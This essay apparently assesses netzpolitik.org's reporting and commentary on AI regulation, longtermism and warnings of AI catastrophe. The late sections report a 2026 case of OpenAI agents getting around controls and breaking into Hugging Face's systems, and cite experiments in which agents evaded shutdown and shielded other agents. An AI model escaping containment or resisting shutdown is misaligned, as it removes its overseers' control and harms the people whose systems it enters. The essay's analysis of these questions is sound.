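An essayist on the site concluded from such harms that newsrooms should avoid image generators. The essayist conceded that not every AI picture is "slop" (mass-produced junk), but objected to the serious hidden harms and to the dangerous concentration of power in tech companies. One newsroom's pictures will hardly affect those harms or that concentration of power, so the advice works better as a refusal to set an example than as a way to reduce harm. The site had itself published generated pictures in 2023. It used one as the background to an earlier interview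 with Miceli about badly paid data workers, and pointed out in the caption that legions of workers stand behind such models.

Other contributors look for uses of AI they can defend. The site reported on a white paper by D64, a digital policy association, and other organisations on how civil society could use AI in a spirit of solidarity, despite its energy use and the dominance of large corporations. In 2023 Constanze Kurz and the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff vented their frustration with the ChatGPT debate and then offered three simple rules for using AI ethically. Another article described how a language model helped a Wikipedia veteran discover chatbot-written entries with invented sources. Miceli likewise told Dachwitz that technology is "not bad per se" and can help workers to organise. These writers' objections seem to depend on who controls a system and who pays for it, which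 leaves room for AI run by others on other terms.

### The Digital Omnibus

The site treats the Digital Omnibus as an example of political favour. Its commentary on the package, "Auf Crash-Kurs mit digitalen Grundrechten" ("On a Collision Course with Digital Fundamental Rights"), is by Ingo Dachwitz. Dachwitz accused the European Commission of eroding fundamental rights instead of simplifying data protection, and of accommodating Big Tech instead of helping European companies. FIfF (2025), an association of computer professionals that reprinted the text in its magazine, summarises the objections:

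- AI companies could train their systems on personal data without asking people, who could only object.
- The AI Act's rules for dangerous systems would start later.
- A narrower definition of personal data would partly exclude pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name.
- Companies and authorities would get more grounds to refuse when people ask to see or delete their data.

The Commission said instead that it wanted to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive. It also argued that the technical standards needed to meet the high-risk duties were not ready. This last point is reasonable, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but it only justifies a delay and has no bearing on the definition of personal data.

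Only some of the package's provisions mainly help Big Tech. One would let any company, including a small firm, train a model on personal data without asking for consent, but this is worth far more to Meta and Google because they already hold the data of billions of users. Later starting dates help every supplier, including European ones that sell software to the police.

Criticism from the German data protection authorities is especially relevant because they would have to apply the new rules. They expected the reform to create new legal uncertainty for companies instead of the relief the Commission gave as its reason for it. The activist Max Schrems said, more dramatically, that the plans would throw out 40 years of European fundamental rights doctrine.

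In spring 2026 the site reported that the package's changes to the AI Act were in their final stage and might gain a ban on sexualised deepfakes, while two important EU institutions were slowing down its data protection half. At the same time, a coalition of 32 organisations was warning of gaps in the AI rules for medical devices and toys. A duty to label AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU was therefore adding some duties while postponing others, and the industry did not get everything it could have wanted.

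### Von der Leyen's forecast

In another commentary, from late 2025, a writer for the site called the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, a parrot of the tech bosses. Von der Leyen had said in May 2025 that people once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that the Commission now expected it in 2026. Scientists objected in an open letter that the forecast repeated the marketing of company heads and had no scientific basis. The commentator agreed and wanted the EU to stop kissing the bosses' feet and watch for harmful developments in AI.

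In 2026, the following year, AI systems did produce computer-checked proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Whether such a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the company that built the system says about it. "Approaching human reasoning" is a vague target, and proving theorems is only one kind of reasoning, but the forecast was much nearer the truth than the word "parrot" suggests. The scientists were still right that a public official should have better grounds for a prediction than the word of people with shares to sell. But those people turned out to be largely right, so their financial interest was a poor reason to think the forecast was false.

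This weakens the claim that the industry merely exaggerates. It also makes the worry about corporate power more serious, because a company that owns a machine able to solve such problems has more influence than one that only pretends to have one.

### Fersen's reply

Fersen disputes the argument that warnings about superintelligence are marketing. Companies do sell superintelligence, Fersen writes, and Mark Zuckerberg promised in July 2025 that Meta would bring a "personal" version of it to everyone. But they fight people who warn of it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a campaign fund with 100 million dollars for AI-friendly candidates in both American parties. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in September 2026 that no new laws or regulations were needed. Fersen argues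 that if warnings raised share prices, the industry would promote them.

Fersen adds that the investor Marc Andreessen uses the same argument as the German sceptics. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen does dismiss people who warn about AI as "paid to be doomers", but he applies the phrase to AI ethicists as well. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists both "tech ethics" and "existential risk" as enemies, so its enemies would include netzpolitik.org. He also uses the argument to oppose regulation, whereas the site's writers want more of it. The resemblance is embarrassing for the sceptics, but it doesn't affect whether they are right about the companies' motives.

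The point about independent scientists is stronger. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, said at the Nobel banquet in 2024 that we have no idea whether we can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves, and that companies driven by short-term profits would not make safety their top priority. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop safer systems. Like netzpolitik.org, LawZero needs donors, and alarm can help to attract them. But that is a much smaller interest than a stake in OpenAI, and marketing cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried.

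Both sides can be right because a warning and a law affect a company differently. A general statement that AI is dangerous costs a company almost nothing and makes its product sound powerful, while an audit or a ban costs it money. OpenAI, for example, joined Anthropic in the September 2026 warnings that *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* criticises, a year after its president had helped to found the campaign fund. The sceptics' argument fits OpenAI's part in the warnings, while Fersen's fits the fund. Also in September 2026, experts told Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, that they doubted the companies' calls to slow down were altruistic.

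Anthropic is a harder case for the sceptics. It supported a Californian transparency law, and in October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused it of using fear to get regulations that suit itself. The law's strictest duties apply to the largest developers, so it is not an obvious way to shut out small competitors. Anthropic may still gain a reputation for responsibility that helps it win customers. The complaint in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* that tech firms set the terms of the debate applies even to a sincere company.

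A more demanding test would be a law that stopped the companies from selling what they warn about. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator exists. A company that used its warnings only as advertising would have good reason to oppose the bill. But opposing it would not prove bad faith, since a company could sincerely fear superintelligence and still think that a ban in one country would leave its development to less careful rivals.

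## What does it say about warnings of an AI catastrophe, and do its reasons hold?

A warning can be both profitable and true, so neither the marketing argument nor Fersen's reply to it settles how dangerous advanced AI is. Contributors to netzpolitik.org also have reasons for scepticism that do not depend on who profits. Some trace the fear of extinction to a philosophy they consider inhumane, or think this fear distracts from the harm AI already does. Others object that talk of machines escaping control lets the companies avoid responsibility.

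### Longtermism as an "inhumane ideology"

In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a pause in developing new AI models, the site interviewed Émile P. Torres. Torres had once written for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, but had since become a critic of longtermism. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Menhard asks where longtermism came from and what is wrong with it.

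Torres starts with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find out how to do the most good. Its first organisation, set up in 2009, looked for the charities that save the most lives. In the early 2010s some members read a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how many people could live if humanity spread through space. They concluded that if the vast majority of people will live in the distant future, anyone who wants to help the greatest number should try to influence that future.

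Torres illustrates this with a calculation based on Bostrom's estimate that the universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital people in computer simulations. An action that affects one in a million of them affects 10⁵² people. About 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty, so the action affects roughly 10⁴³ times as many people as ending that poverty would. A longtermist would also multiply by the chance that the action works, but even a chance of one in a trillion trillion leaves an expected 10²⁸ people affected.

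The result depends on the colonisation of space. Torres also mentions Carl Sagan's 1983 estimate of 500 trillion future people, which assumed that humanity stays on Earth for ten million years. One in a million of those is 500 million, fewer than the number of people now in poverty. The larger figure outweighs present poverty only if one accepts a chain of guesses about space travel and about whether simulated people can feel anything, which Torres doubts.

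In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to such sums in general. Researchers get the probabilities by polling experts for their personal judgements, not by observing how often something happens, as one can with coin tosses. If the number of future people is large enough, any guess above zero will outweigh any present concern. The sums also leave no room for rights, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would produce a larger total. These are good reasons not to set priorities by multiplying tiny chances by enormous populations.

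Torres goes further and warns that people who believe a perfect future depends on them might decide to kill "maybe 10 million people" who stand in the way. Torres also complains that the theory treats people as containers for happiness, when happiness matters because it is good for people.

The site does little to challenge any of this. Menhard's introduction describes the movement under the heading "An inhumane ideology", and a later heading refers to "the phantasma of superintelligence". Menhard does ask whether more people would also mean more problems, but otherwise mostly prompts Torres or agrees, at one point saying "That is very concerning". No longtermist gets to reply. This matters most where Torres says that Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky want to leave the development of superintelligence to people like themselves, because that is a serious accusation against named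 people.

A longtermist could have replied that one can worry about AI without counting people who are not yet born. Suppose advanced AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. That would mean 80 million expected deaths. Nobody knows whether 1 percent is close to the truth, and the complaint about false precision applies to this number too. But even a one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the risk is minute, not just that nobody can measure it.

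The worry about violence isn't a reason to reject this simpler concern either, as long as the people who hold it accept limits on what they may do to others. German constitutional law sets such limits. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. Someone can accept that ruling and still want the state to prevent a catastrophe by lawful means.

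Torres may well be right that longtermism has shaped research at OpenAI and DeepMind. That would help explain why people there began to think about superintelligence, but whether such a system would obey them is a technical question that the interview hardly addresses.

### Do the warnings distract from present harm?

Torres's other main objection is that longtermism makes present problems look trivial. Bostrom called disasters such as the Second World War and the AIDS pandemic "mere ripples on the great sea of life". Torres says that on that scale, climate change could kill tens of millions of people and still be a "little hiccup", so a donor with limited money would spend it on superintelligence instead.

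In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads AlgorithmWatch's journalism, accuses the industry of using this effect deliberately. In 1953, American cigarette makers agreed to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. AI companies, according to Kayser-Bril, instead flood the debate with risks that might arise in future.

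Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments, they showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity, others described present harms such as bias, and others stressed its benefits. People who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe in any case.

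This is good evidence against the idea that the public has room for only one worry about AI. But reading a few headlines once is different from hearing about the apocalypse for months. The experiments also measured opinion, whereas much of the complaint is about money, laws and experts' time, which are more limited. If a parliamentary committee spends an hour on superintelligence, it has an hour less for police databases. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, complains that journalists ask her every day when AI will take control, and that answering them takes up a lot of her time.

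Müller and Spielkamp offer some figures and cases on money and influence. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism, has given 336 million dollars for AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but showing distraction would require evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance, or that Heinrich neglected such subjects. The Senate's forums had sessions on jobs, elections and privacy as well as on doomsday scenarios.

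The European case that matters most to netzpolitik.org doesn't fit the theory well either. The European Commission justified the Digital Omnibus on economic grounds, not by saying that Europe should worry about extinction instead. The hope of economic gain seems to have damaged the AI Act more than the fear of superintelligence has.

AlgorithmWatch's position is more moderate than the word "distraction" suggests. It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while existing models already need rules. Müller and Spielkamp also describe how present violations of rights could lead to a catastrophe. If these violations erode democracy, governments may lose the ability to act together when a larger danger arrives. Müller and Spielkamp call this about as plausible a path to collapse as a disobedient AI. That is a guess of the kind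 they criticise, though they ask for more attention to it, not absolute priority.

However, they are too pessimistic when they write that dialogue is impossible while longtermist calculations dominate. People who disagree about the far future can still vote for independent inspectors with access to a company's systems, who could look for both discrimination and signs that a model evades its controls.

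### Who answers for a system that breaks out?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, joined the call (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for pacing AI development. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants outside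 evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally agreements with authoritarian states as far as possible. Anthropic has committed to having the evaluators.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch answered two days later in the guest commentary *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis*. He opens with a 1911 poem about the end of the world and mocks the new version, in which AI escapes from the lab, seizes power and kills us all. His mockery fits some of the headlines better than it fits Amodei's argument for slowing down, which concerns a botnet and economic damage that would then grow.

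Spielkamp's main argument comes from Dignum. Hacking, acquiring resources and self-improvement are actions in the real world that require computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. An agent with wide powers and no supervision therefore results from a failure of management, not from a property of the technology. The United States has harsh laws against computer intrusion, which its governments have used to threaten activists with long prison sentences. Spielkamp thinks Altman and his employees should have to fear prison too, but sees no sign that they do.

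He supports this with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Humanity has come close to nuclear war several times because the systems for monitoring the other side failed. Nobody concluded that the weapons had got out of control and were to blame. Instead, people tried to build control mechanisms, and they are still trying.

Spielkamp treats autonomy as a matter of degree and concedes that current generative AI can act more autonomously than a pocket calculator, which clearly raises the risk that it does damage. He also quotes the technology critic Brian Merchant, who says the reports are at once hype, a real threat to infrastructure and a sign that AI companies have too much power.

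OpenAI's technical report, the primary account of the break-in, supports Spielkamp on responsibility but not on access. It confirms that the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and intruded into Hugging Face's systems, and that nobody intended this. The models were trying to solve a cybersecurity test, and people at OpenAI had chosen to run it with certain safeguards switched off to see what the models could really do. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) adds that the company had missed several earlier signs of such behaviour and failed to act on them. But OpenAI gave the agents only computing power and a goal, and they gained access to Hugging Face without anyone granting it.

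OpenAI's responsibility for the intrusion gives it a strong reason to prevent another, but does not show that it can. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't show this either. Governments built controls for those weapons because they took the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, and luck played a part in several narrow escapes. Nuclear warheads also don't try to escape containment, whereas the agents in July did something very similar.

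Punishment also has limits, because American law on computer intrusion generally requires intent. Prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone at OpenAI of a break-in that nobody there wanted. Civil liability is more promising, because a court can order a careless company to pay even if it meant no harm. It works best when the company can afford the damage and someone is left to sue. For anything larger, the law has to require precautions in advance. Amodei's outside evaluators would be one such precaution, so Spielkamp's demand for control is closer to Amodei's first step than the tone of the commentary suggests.

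### Rudl on the companies' bet

Tomas Rudl's staff commentary *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* followed on 30 September, a week after the heads of AI companies repeated their warnings before the UN Security Council. Rudl writes that we should slowly start to take them seriously, but not at their word. He leaves open whether an apocalypse is imminent, because he thinks it doesn't take the worst possible accident to show how destructive AI and its makers can be. His examples include agents that break into government websites and AI's part in bombings that killed schoolchildren.

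Most of the commentary concerns a financial disaster instead. AI companies are betting on markets that don't yet exist, and Rudl cites an estimate that planned spending on American data centres would average 3.6 percent of the country's economic output. He compares the companies to the banks of the last financial crisis, which had become too big to fail, so taxpayers had to rescue them. Palantir's head, Alex Karp, recently suggested nationalising AI companies because otherwise every one of his customers would sue. Rudl takes this as a wish to hand the risk to the public while keeping the profits.

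He finds European politicians no more consistent. In her State of the Union speech, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned of the dangers of self-learning models and praised the AI Act as an important step towards a safety net. She did not mention that the EU had loosened the Act's duties for high-risk uses in May, or that the Commission had withdrawn its proposal for an AI liability directive the year before. This is the best example on the site of talk about future danger coinciding with weaker protection in the present, although it doesn't show that one caused the other.

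The withdrawn directive matters for the argument about responsibility. It would have helped injured people prove that a company's carelessness had caused their loss, which is hard when the evidence lies inside the company's software. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They deal with injuries, damaged property and lost data, but would do little for someone unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm.

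Rudl's position is easier to defend than a flat dismissal. But a government cannot leave open for long whether the danger is imminent, because that determines how much time it has to act. The EU spent more than two years on the liability directive before abandoning it. If Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is even roughly right, a new attempt would come too late to influence what companies build in that time.

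### Can people stay in control?

On the day Spielkamp's commentary appeared, the Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comment, published nine researchers' views on Amodei's proposals. Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, consider the proposals sensible starting points that need more work, and the risks real but almost impossible to quantify. The centre itself notes that the companies have an interest in publicity, and in warning of accidents in advance to protect themselves from blame.

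Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety in Stuttgart, considers a sudden takeover unlikely and expects a gradual loss of control. People hand decisions to systems whose individual outputs nobody checks any more, and eventually lack the time and technical means to take those decisions back. In experiments, agents have already evaded shutdown commands and protected other agents from being switched off. Such systems do little damage while their access is limited, but the damage grows with their access rights. Hagendorff calls the Hugging Face incident an example of this, not an outlier.

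In this account, people grant the access, as Dignum says, but still lose control because they may grant it in many small steps that each look harmless. The account also gives the sceptics some support. Hagendorff dismisses the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity as false precision, because no method leads to that number. He also doubts Amodei's plan, because Amodei wants the United States to extend its lead over China, and an arms race is hard to reconcile with a coordinated slowdown. Independent checks would also need qualified people, and Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense.
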